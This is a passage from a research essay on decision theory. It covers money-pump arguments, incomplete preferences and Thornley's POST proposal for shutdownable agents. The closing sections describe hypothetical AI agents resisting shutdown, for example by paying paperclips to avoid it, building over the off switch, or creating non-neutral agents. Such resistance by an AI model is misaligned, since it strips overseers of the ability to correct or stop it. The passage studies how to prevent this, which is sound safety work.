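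The traditional requirement is that the current class and action determine the probabilities of the next class and reward, whatever the earlier history. Solving the simplified problem then solves the original exactly. Hutter proves that a much weaker condition is enough. Suppose that, for each action, any two histories in the same class have values that differ by at most ε, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. We can then average over the histories in each class using any weights, and the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ again sets how much later rewards count. If ε is zero, the policy is optimal. This is the equal-values condition applied to histories, which is why the weights don't matter.

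Histories in the same class can therefore lead to quite different futures. In one of Hutter's examples with a fixed policy, two situations belong to the same class, but one leads back to that class half the time and the other never does. Dean and Givan's method, described earlier, would separate them, but the agent can safely treat them as one because they have equal values.

It isn't enough for the best action to be the same throughout a class. Hutter gives an example with two situations, 0 and 1, and two actions.

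| Action | Reward in 0 | Reward in 1 | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | Always 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1, with equal chances |

An agent that cares only about its next reward should choose α in both situations. Suppose we merge them into one class and weight each situation by how often the agent would be in it. An agent that always chooses α is always in situation 0 and averages a reward of 1/6, while one that always chooses β spends half its time in each situation and averages 1/4. β is therefore the better choice in the merged problem, even though it gives a lower immediate reward in both situations. As in the beach example, the values within the class are unequal and the weights depend on what the agent does. The same example works for any γ below 0.4, and Hutter reports that others work for every γ below 1.

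Hutter also gives an upper bound on the number of classes an agent needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are m actions, then (3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))ᵐ classes are enough to come within ε′ of the best possible value, however complicated the environment is. With two actions, γ = 0.5 and ε′ = 0.1, this is 240² = 57,600 classes. The bound grows quickly for agents that care about the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 5, which is the same share of the largest possible total reward, it is 360 billion classes.

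These classes group histories by the values of their actions under the best policy, but anyone who knew those values could read off the best policy directly. Hutter acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that a learning algorithm could instead compare many candidate groupings and keep the coarsest one that preserves the estimated values. He sketches how such a search might work but leaves most of the details to later research.

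## Does an agent with inconsistent preferences lose by its own lights?

The agent that seemed to cycle between beach, museum and cinema lost nothing, because its class of beach days included days that differed in a way it cared about. To see whether a genuine inconsistency leads to a loss, we can keep the classes fixed and assume that the agent is indifferent between the members of each class. The agent then loses by its own lights if its preferences lead it to a result that those same preferences rank below another available result.

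Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that inconsistent agents do lose in this way. One of the book's examples is a coffee drinker with cyclic preferences that a sensible person might have. Let A, B and C be coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same they prefer the one with less sugar, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they have a sweet tooth, so they prefer C to A.

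### A pump that works against foresight

In the simplest pump, the drinker starts with A. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus a penny. The drinker accepts each offer and ends up with A⁻, which is the same coffee and a penny less.

Gustafsson doesn't find this version convincing, because a drinker who knows all the offers in advance can work backwards from the last one. They would take A⁻ over B at the third offer, so accepting the second offer would lead to A⁻. They would rather keep C, so they would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets them C, which they prefer to A, and they pay nothing.

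Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a money pump to exploit agents who reason like this. In the pump that Gustafsson relies on in the later book, the drinker again starts with A, but the costly offer comes first.

| Offer | If the drinker accepts | If the drinker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a penny to end the offers | A⁻ | Go to offer 2 |
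| 2. Exchange A for B | B | Go to offer 3 |
| 3. Exchange A for C | C | A |

The drinker would accept offer 3, since they prefer C to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A⁻ and B, so they pay the penny. They could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

The argument from this loss to the irrationality of the cycle has six premises:

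1. Price: if an agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after some small loss.
2. Separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on what it has passed up.
3. Foresight: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
4. Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free.
5. Possibility: this series of offers could happen.
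6. No luck: if some preferences would force an irrational choice in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The third premise looks vulnerable, because a drinker who reaches offer 3 has already made a mistake and might stop trusting their own judgement. Gustafsson answers this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the drinker could reach offer 3 without making a mistake. They would then choose rationally there and take C, which would make refusing offer 2 a mistake. This contradicts the supposition, so the drinker can reach offer 3 only by making a mistake, and the same reasoning applies to offer 2. The drinker therefore needs to trust their judgement only at points they can reach without a mistake, and the only choice that isn't a mistake is to pay the penny at once.

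The loss can be much larger than a penny. The trader can plan more rounds of the same three exchanges, starting with the most expensive offer and lowering the price by a penny each round. If the drinker's preferences between cups don't change as they get poorer, they will pay $1 million at the first offer to avoid a series of about 300 million offers.

Gustafsson extends the argument to agents whose cycle includes indifference. Suppose another drinker cares only about taste. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would pay ten cents to have three lumps instead of one. A trader can give them a cent to go from three lumps to two and another to go from two to one, then charge ten cents to go back to three, leaving them eight cents poorer. This assumes that a cent is enough to break their indifference. If it isn't, their attitude resembles an incomplete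 preference, which needs a different money pump. For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in its chances.

Gustafsson explicitly sets aside whether anyone is likely to meet such a trader and whether cyclic preferences do any harm in practice, so none of this is a forecast.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

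The upfront pump catches only drinkers who plan in a particular way.

| Chooser | Method | Result | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Follows the plan it likes best now, without asking whether it will keep to it | B or C, nothing paid | Foresight |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and does the best it can given those | A⁻ | None |
| Resolute | Adopts a plan and keeps to it | A, nothing paid | Separability |

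The naive drinker has no single best plan, because A, B and C each lose to one of the others. Gustafsson suggests rejecting an option in such cases if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out only A⁻, since A beats both A⁻ and B, the one cup that A⁻ beats. So a naive drinker refuses offer 1. They may intend to keep A, but at offer 3 they change their mind and take C.

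The same drinker can lose in the simplest money pump. They may accept the first two offers to get B, then decide at the third that they would rather pay for A. So a trader has to know how an agent plans as well as what it prefers.

### Defending the cycle

A defender of cyclic preferences can say that the sophisticated drinker made no mistake. Keeping A was never really available, because the drinker couldn't make their later self refuse C, and A⁻ was better than what they would otherwise have got. Gustafsson agrees that paying was the right choice at that point, but criticises the preferences because they are why the drinker can't rely on their later self.

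Another defence recommends self-regulation, which means avoiding any option that might lead to a result one would reject in a direct choice between all the plans. The drinker would reject A⁻ in such a choice, so they refuse offer 1. Gustafsson replies with a pump that adds a random draw. The drinker holds a ticket that gives one, two or three lumps with equal probability. After the draw, the trader will offer to exchange one lump for three, two for one, or three for two, at a price of two cents. The drinker would accept in every case, but each number of lumps would still have a probability of one third, so the only overall change would be the loss of two cents. Foreseeing this, the drinker pays one cent before the draw to cancel the later offer. Self-regulation doesn't help, because paying one cent now and paying two cents later are both worse than keeping the original ticket for free, which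 isn't an available option.

This money pump needs the extra premise that an agent prefers one lottery to another if both offer the same chances of the same prizes but the second comes with less money. This premise is hard to reject, and it doesn't require the drinker to compare any two cups.

Some critics think money-pump arguments would also condemn coherent agents, since an endless series of offers seems to exploit them too. Suppose each offer adds money and the agent may stop at any time, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer, because the agent would foresee the penalty and refuse the first. Any coherent agent must still pass up some certain gain in this case, so the money-pump argument condemns only paying for what one could have kept.

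### The Allais pump

Arbital describes a money pump for agents that violate independence, using gambles decided by two ten-sided dice that give a number from 00 to 99. The agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is a 10% chance of playing the matching gamble in the first pair and a 90% chance of nothing, so independence requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way.

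A switch determines which gamble the agent holds. On setting A, it wins $1 million if the number is 90 or more. On setting B, it wins $5 million if the number is 91 or more. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a penny to move it to B for the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die, which gives the tens digit, then shows 9, setting A guarantees $1 million while B offers a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to switch back. If it shows anything else, both settings pay nothing and the agent leaves the switch alone.

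The agent has the same chance of the same prize as if it had never touched the switch, but it is one penny poorer in nine cases out of ten and two pennies poorer in the tenth.

An agent with foresight realises that it would switch back, so it keeps its money and leaves the switch at A. It must then settle for the 10% chance of $1 million, although it would rather have the 9% chance of $5 million. A trader can still exploit this agent with the kind of money pump Gustafsson builds for violations of independence. The trader starts the switch at B, lets the agent move it to A for free if the first die shows 9, and offers beforehand to disable the switch for a penny. The agent pays because it can't trust itself to leave the switch at B, which would have given it the same 9% chance of $5 million for free.

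A resolute agent decides before the roll to leave the switch at B, and pays nothing. But if the first die shows 9, it has to refuse a guaranteed $1 million that it now prefers. If the number is then exactly 90, which happens in one run out of a hundred, it ends up with nothing.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, had already argued against Allais's and Ellsberg's choices by considering them in sequence. The 2022 book includes a money pump for the classic Allais lotteries, L1 to L4. The agent gets L2 if a coin lands heads and L3 if it lands tails. Since it prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, it will then pay two cents to exchange L2 for L1 or L3 for L4. But before the toss, its chances are the same with or without the exchanges: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. An agent with foresight will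 therefore pay a cent before the toss to prevent the exchanges. Since they leave the overall risk unchanged, even a very cautious agent has no reason to think they are worth two cents.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider agents that care how well they know the odds. Suppose an agent would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that there is life on other planets, and would rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. It can learn whether a bet on heads and a bet on life would have the same result.

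If the two bets have the same result, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on life, and a bet on tails the same as a bet on no life. If the results differ, a bet on life pays the same as a bet on tails, and a bet on no life the same as a bet on heads. On learning that they differ, the agent must find tails at least as good as heads, or heads at least as good as tails. If it finds tails at least as good, it will no longer prefer heads to life, whichever of the two it learns. If it finds heads at least as good, it will no longer prefer tails to no life, again whichever it learns. A sophisticated agent will therefore pay a small sum not to learn whether the results match, since it would otherwise exchange a bet it now prefers for one it now thinks worse.

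The proof assumes that the agent can rank all its bets, that its tastes don't change, and that it ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out. Elga and Gustafsson construct a separate series of offers for naive agents, which wouldn't pay to avoid the information.

### What keeping to a plan involves

Resolute choice avoids all of these pumps, so it matters how an agent could choose resolutely. Gustafsson finds six accounts of how in the literature and rejects them all as defences of inconsistent preferences.

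On the simplest account, the agent keeps to its plan even when it would prefer not to. The coffee drinker refuses C at offer 3 despite preferring it to A. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a preference is supposed to reflect everything the agent cares about, including its plans. Alternatively, adopting the plan might change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants C. This would defeat the pump, but only because the agent's preferences would no longer be cyclic, so it doesn't answer the argument against cyclic preferences.

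Adopting a plan might instead make it impossible to do anything else. But then the agent has an option to bind itself at the start, which the original series of offers didn't include. If we add that option at a high enough price, the agent won't take it and will face the original problem again.

Two other accounts appeal to a desire to be steadfast. The first treats it as a desire about one's other desires, and the second makes steadfastness part of each outcome. The second would split A into "one lump, plan kept" and "one lump, plan abandoned". We have ruled this out by fixing the classes, and Gustafsson also thinks it irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake. On the last account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart. This doesn't help the drinker, who prefers to depart, but it matters more for agents with incomplete preferences.

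These objections are about whether a resolute agent is rational, but an agent can keep its money without being rational in this sense. A program that stored its plan and carried it out without reconsidering would refuse all three offers. To an observer, it would behave like a customer who likes one lump of sugar and doesn't waste money.

### Grace's doubt

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a money pump like the taxi cycle. Yudkowsky pays a penny to exchange one kind of pizza for another, then makes two free exchanges that return him to the kind he started with. Katja Grace pointed out that this loss is also the sum of three changes that he wanted. She questioned why he should reform because of the lost penny and ignore the improvements, if his preferences endorse each change.

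Grace's main example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Suppose it has four apples. It sells two for $1 each, then buys one for $2, leaving it with three. It regards every exchange as fair, so four apples seem to be worth the same to it as three. It can also gain an apple by selling one for $2 and buying two for $1 each. With enough exchanges, it can get from any number of apples to any other, or from any sum of money to any other.

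The inconsistency spreads to whatever else the agent trades. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two. Grace wasn't sure that an inconsistency must spread to everything. A reader suggested that an agent could contain it by refusing some trades, as people do when they won't put a price on what they hold sacred.

An agent that can justify any valuation can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace observed that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything and tend to become more coherent over time. She wanted an explanation that also covered minds very different from ours.

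Whether the agent loses by its own lights depends largely on how we interpret its chain of trades. The agent accepts every step from four apples to three, but we can infer that it considers three apples as good as four only if its indifference is transitive, which we can't assume of an inconsistent agent. It may well prefer four apples when asked to compare them directly. That preference would conflict with its chain of trades, and the axioms require them to be consistent without determining which the agent should revise.

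### Three replies to Grace

One reply is that the agent has a stable preference for money, as Arbital assumes of the taxi passenger. If the passenger would keep that preference however their other preferences changed, they must give up a preference about cities. Without the assumption, the passenger could satisfy the axioms equally well by becoming indifferent to both cities and money. A preference for money may well survive, but only in agents that have other uses for money and don't enjoy the trades themselves. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which contains *Why MEU?*, includes an exercise on finding such assumptions in the money-pump argument.

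The agent could also compare whole plans instead of single steps. Before the first offer, the coffee drinker can see that refusing everything yields A and that paying yields A⁻. Grace could answer that the drinker also prefers A⁻ to B, B to C and C to A, a chain that puts A⁻ above A. But the drinker prefers A⁻ only to B, and prefers A to B as well, so A⁻ has no advantage over A in any direct comparison. The drinker therefore has a reason not to pay that doesn't depend on which part of the cycle we trust.

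If an agent loses money because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the loss doesn't show it how to reform, since its preferences still form a cycle. *One path to coherence* argues that if the agent's own preferences contained a correct way out of the cycle, it wouldn't have the cycle. The essay describes an agent that becomes coherent by keeping its behaviour and changing what it cares about, so that it wants to respond to each offer the way it already does. This agent keeps losing money, but it is no longer worse off by its own lights.

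The third reply treats inconsistency as a conflict between parts of the agent. AI Impacts compares it to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside the main business the next. The company wastes effort even if no executive tries to thwart the others. Similarly, the coffee drinker has one concern for less sugar and another for sweetness. These concerns favour different cups, but neither is served when the drinker pays a penny and still has the same cup. This explains why the pressure is towards coherence, provided that each part has fairly stable aims.

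An agent with a single, erratic way of valuing things may have no such parts. AI Impacts notes that a creature that always values a red ball at 12 blue ones is much like one that values them inconsistently, only a little less wasteful. Suppose the inconsistent creature trades 14 blue balls for a red one and later trades the red one back for 10. It has lost four blue balls, which it wanted however it valued the red one. But it would also have traded 10 blue balls for the red one and later traded it back for 14, so whether it loses or gains from its inconsistency depends on who chooses the trades.

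### Which losses are the agent's own?

An agent whose strict preferences form a cycle loses by its own lights if it wants to keep its money whichever of its concerns is strongest at the time, doesn't value the trades themselves, and judges each offer by what it can still get. Someone also has to make offers suited to the way it plans. If the agent has no settled preference for money or anything else it gives up, Grace's doubt still applies, because there is no fixed standard by which it has lost.

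Indifference alone doesn't force a loss. The agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2 may refuse any trade it considers no better than keeping what it has. For it to lose by its own lights, a trader has to add a small inducement to each exchange, and the agent must still prefer more apples or more money when it compares the results directly.

Grace's doubt applies less to violations of independence. The agent with the switch can have a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, in which a 9% chance of $5 million is better than the same chance with a penny less, and no chain of its preferences ranks them the other way. When it pays to disable the switch, it does worse by a ranking it holds throughout. Its best defence is to reject separability, either by keeping to its plan or by letting the risks it has already survived affect how it values what is left. It then leaves the switch at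 B when the die shows 9, and has no reason to pay anyone to disable it.

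## Must an agent be able to rank every class against every other?

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, meaning that the agent can rank any two outcomes. An agent with incomplete preferences may escape them, but it still isn't coherent, because completeness is one of the four axioms. If such an agent can avoid every loss, then removing wasteful behaviour from an agent need not turn it into an expected utility maximiser. This possibility also underlies a proposal for building AI that lets people switch it off.

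### Gaps and indifference

Suppose someone choosing a career cares about enjoyment and pay. They think enjoyment deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight but can't be more precise, so they prefer one career to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

| Career | Enjoyment | Pay | Score if enjoyment counts for 40% | Score if enjoyment counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
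| A: accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A⁻: accountant on lower pay | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| B: musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A scores better than A⁻ in both columns, so the person prefers A. B scores worse than both accounting jobs in one column and better than both in the other, so the person has no preference between B and either of them. Philosophers call this lack of preference a preferential gap.

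Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after one option is slightly improved. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh. The person in the table needs a much larger change, because they have no preference either way when the accountant's pay is anywhere from about 6.7 to 15.

No single utility function can represent these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A and A⁻ would each have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other. But a set of utility functions, one for each weight, can represent them if the agent prefers one option to another only when every function assigns it higher utility. Nau (2006) proves a general result of this kind in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility, preferences that satisfy the remaining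 axioms can be represented by a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. In Nau's basic version, the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world.

An agent with a gap still has to choose, and like an indifferent agent, it may choose differently each time. Gaps also make the earlier test, in which an agent paid a cent for each of three fruits in a circle, harder to interpret. Those payments rule out indifference, but an agent with gaps between all three fruits might make them too.

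### A loss that the preferences permit

Suppose the person starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange for A, then A⁻ in exchange for B. The person doesn't prefer A to B, so they may accept the first offer. They don't prefer B to A⁻, so they may accept the second. If they accept both, they end up with A⁻, although they could have kept A.

Unlike the coffee drinker's cycle, these preferences allow the loss but don't force it. The person could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. If they decide on each offer by tossing a fair coin, they end up with A⁻ a quarter of the time.

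In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used this point to argue that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which imply that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility. He examined the theorems that people often cite as proof of this claim and found that none of them implies it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey are representation theorems, and none of the three is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that a bettor with inconsistent probabilities can face a certain loss, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. Money pump arguments do concern preferences and losses, but they rely on premises that might be false.

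The argument that incomplete preferences can lead an agent into a loss relies on a doubtful premise, that the agent ignores options it has already turned down. Thornley suggested a rule that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has turned down. An agent that has exchanged A for B will then refuse A⁻, because it turned down A and prefers A to A⁻.

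The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A and must now choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have passed up A to choose between two worse options.

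This is a form of resolute choice, but a less demanding one than the coffee drinker's. The coffee drinker had to refuse a cup they preferred, while this agent only has to let its earlier choice break a tie.

The agent must also consider later offers, as another example shows. Suppose the trader offers B for A, and then A⁺, an accounting job with higher pay, for B. An agent that trades only for something it prefers will refuse the first offer and keep A, although it could have had A⁺. Thornley therefore proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Here, it trades A for B, then either keeps B or trades it for A⁺.

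A person can have a gap between two jobs but a clear preference between lotteries over them. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two envelopes contains A and which contains B, and someone adds a small pay rise to whichever job is in the right-hand envelope. However the coin lands, the person has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. But both envelopes offer the same chances of the same jobs, and only the right-hand one adds a pay rise. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that rationality requires preferring the envelope with the pay rise. The utility functions in the table also rank that envelope higher, since each envelope averages 5 in both columns before the rise.

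### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem comes closest to what Thornley denied. It covers policies for acting on observations when the agent doesn't know its circumstances. Such a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability.

For example, suppose policy X scores 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, policy Y scores 0 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and policy Z scores 1 either way. Neither X nor Y alone dominates Z, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss does, because it averages 2 whether or not it rains. There is also no probability of rain at which Z maximises expected utility, because at least one of X and Y always averages 2 or more.

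The example gives each result a single number, which, as Thornley pointed out, assumes complete preferences. Without complete preferences, we can't describe a policy by the list of numbers that the theorem's proof uses to find the probabilities.

One defender of the theorem answered that a money pump could justify the missing axiom, because an agent with no preference between two goods won't object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a losing cycle. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule will object to the swap that would complete the loss. The defender then asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and suggested that Thornley's agents avoided domination only as a rock does, by having no preferences. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent to everything, which would make its preferences complete.

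Another participant suggested an agent that collects apples and bananas. It prefers one bundle to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. Suppose it exchanges three apples and three bananas for five apples and one banana. A trader then offers three apples and two bananas. The agent has no preference between this bundle and the one it holds, but it refuses because the bundle it originally gave up was better than the one on offer. Such an agent can want any amount of fruit, so it is not much like a rock, which has no preferences.

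Other critics argued more modestly that an agent with incomplete preferences has to do more to avoid dominated strategies, and Thornley accepted this. An agent can avoid them by having complete preferences that satisfy the other axioms. If its preferences are incomplete, it can still avoid them, but it needs foresight and must stick to a suitable rule.

### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen turned the blocking rule into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences neither force nor permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Instead of transitivity, the theorems require only that no chain of "at least as good" comparisons leads in a circle if one of the comparisons is strict.

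Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. The agent first discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Among the plans left, it picks one that was never worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. In the A⁻ pump, once the person has given up A, the first step leaves both B and A⁻, and the second leaves only B.

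The rule makes even a naive chooser invulnerable if it knows all the offers in advance. The same holds under uncertainty if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the chooser plans to do after that event.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice, but it can't predict what it would do at a gap. Petersen has it solve the problem once for each choice it might make there, then compare the solutions. With this procedure, the full rule guarantees invulnerability, even if the probabilities of events depend on the agent's later plans. The first step of the rule isn't enough on its own. Resolute choosers are the easiest case, because they carry out an acceptable plan.

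### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Even if an agent can safely keep gaps in its preferences, it may have a reason to remove them. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that incomplete preferences needn't lead to a dominated strategy. He proposed thinking of a system with such preferences as a committee of agents, each with its own utility function and a veto. Wentworth later changed his mind and, with David Lorell, wrote *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) to explain why.

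Their example is a shared pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

John and David get random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

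Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that in 20 cases out of 100 their last offer would be to swap mushroom for anchovy, and in 50 it would be to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Under the contract, John allows the first swap, and David allows the second with a probability of 40%, settled by a random draw at the start. On average, they gain 20 anchovy pizzas and give up 20, so the net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Each person's average utility rises by 0.2.

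If David loses his veto, the pair rank all five toppings. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other. Both compare the same way with every other topping, so we can give them the same utility. In either case, a single utility function describes which trades the pair are willing to make. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit in advance in ways that fill the gaps.

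They acknowledge some problems. David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign a contract. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept a pizza they disliked to exchange it later. They might also disagree about which offers to expect, in which case there may be no contract that suits them both.

Thornley replied that the contract improves on a bad rule for trading. If David and John know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, the Caprice Rule already requires them to give up mushroom, and they don't need a contract. If they can't foresee the second offer, they won't notice what they have missed, so their loss gives them no reason to change. A designer with more foresight might change them, but that pressure would come from outside the agent.

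Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent must pick A or B, and is equally likely to face either of two series of offers. In the first, picking B leads to an offer of A⁺, so picking A is a mistake. In the second, picking A leads to an offer of B⁺, so picking B is a mistake. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first series instead has a 60% chance, making the agent always pick B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%, while giving it foresight reduces that chance to zero.

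Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades will come, so short-sightedness isn't the only problem. Thornley handles this by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If trading mushroom for anchovy gives the agent only a 50% chance of later being offered pepperoni, the agent compares mushroom with a lottery between anchovy and pepperoni. It may have no preference between these, and then neither choice is a mistake by its own standard.

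Wentworth also noticed that the agents in Thornley's examples never object to filling the gaps in their preferences. Thornley agreed that this was a serious limitation. An agent's usual reason for keeping its preferences doesn't apply to these gaps. If it has a gap between X and Y and comes to prefer X, it will choose X, which it already considered acceptable. Thornley suggested that training might have to give the agent a reason to protect the gap.

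### Does the blocking rule fill the gaps anyway?

Some critics argue that an agent following the rule already behaves as if its preferences were complete. After it trades A for B, it refuses A⁻, which looks like a preference for B over A⁻. Each such choice seems to fill a gap in the agent's preferences, so after enough choices there might be no gaps left. Petersen calls this process trammelling.

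Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show it preferred hay, because either plan was acceptable at the start. A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent settles on a plan.

An agent can't include options in its original plan if it hasn't thought of them until they appear. Petersen proves that, for such an agent, the rule fills no gaps when no new options appear. When they do appear, the number of options that can't be ranked against each other limits how many gaps the rule can fill, however many choices the agent faces.

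Much of the disagreement depends on what evidence we allow. A utility maximiser could have produced any single run of the agent's choices, but Shah's construction shows that this is true of every agent. We can test whether the agent's preferences are complete by resetting it and offering it separate choices. Thornley's agent always takes A⁺ over A, but when offered B against either of these accounting jobs, it sometimes takes B and sometimes the accounting job. An agent with complete preferences might choose at random between A and B because it is indifferent, but it would then reliably take A⁺ over B. So the rule doesn't make the agent's preferences complete, although it limits how their incompleteness shows up within one run.

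### Agents that don't rank different lifespans

Thornley wants to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, a slight improvement to the long one will make it want to stay on. An agent with a gap between the two trajectories can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

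In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Trajectories of the same length form a class. The agent can care about differences within a class, such as how much money it makes for its user, but it never prefers a trajectory in one class to a trajectory in another.

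Here, preferring an option means always choosing it, and having no preference means choosing at random. Thornley argues that a POST agent still would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Resisting and allowing shutdown both give every length some probability, so the agent is choosing between lotteries over the same lengths.

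The argument from POST to allowing shutdown has three steps:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same set of lengths. This follows from POST and some further conditions.
2. If the agent has no preference between several prizes, it won't pay to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no favourite ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour.
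3. The agent therefore won't pay to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality.

"Pay" here means accepting a worse result for some length without getting a better one for any other length. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
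|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because it gets one more paperclip by doing so, whether shutdown comes early or late.

Representing the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions shows why the argument needs its second step. Each function counts paperclips and adds a constant c to every late shutdown, and the set includes a function for every number c. All the functions rank trajectories of the same length the same way, but they differ on how to rank any two of different lengths, as POST requires. The expected utility of resisting minus that of allowing is 0.6 + 0.8c, which is positive if c = 0 and negative if c = −1. An agent that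 preferred an option only when every function ranked it higher would therefore have no preference between the two, and might resist at random. The ice-cream principle rules this out, so Thornley's proposal requires more than incomplete preferences.

Neutrality doesn't prevent all resistance to shutdown. An agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. It might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips in that case. Allowing shutdown would then no longer be better for every length of time the agent might run. Thornley thinks resistance of this kind would use few resources, be weak and be easy to notice. The agent could also create other agents that aren't neutral, though copying itself would be easier.

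In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether the problem is hard enough to need such a design. Thorstad points out that Thornley's case for its difficulty assumes that agents are indifferent between histories that differ only in whether they tried to interfere with the off switch. An agent that respects people's wishes might treat ignoring a request to shut down as a separate outcome, much as Sen's dinner guest distinguishes taking the last apple from taking one of two. A request is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. Thornley would answer that we may fail to train agents to care about such things, and that POST is meant as a safeguard for that case.

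### Training POST agents

In the first experiment, Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. They used a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent goes through the same grid many times, and its reward on run i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

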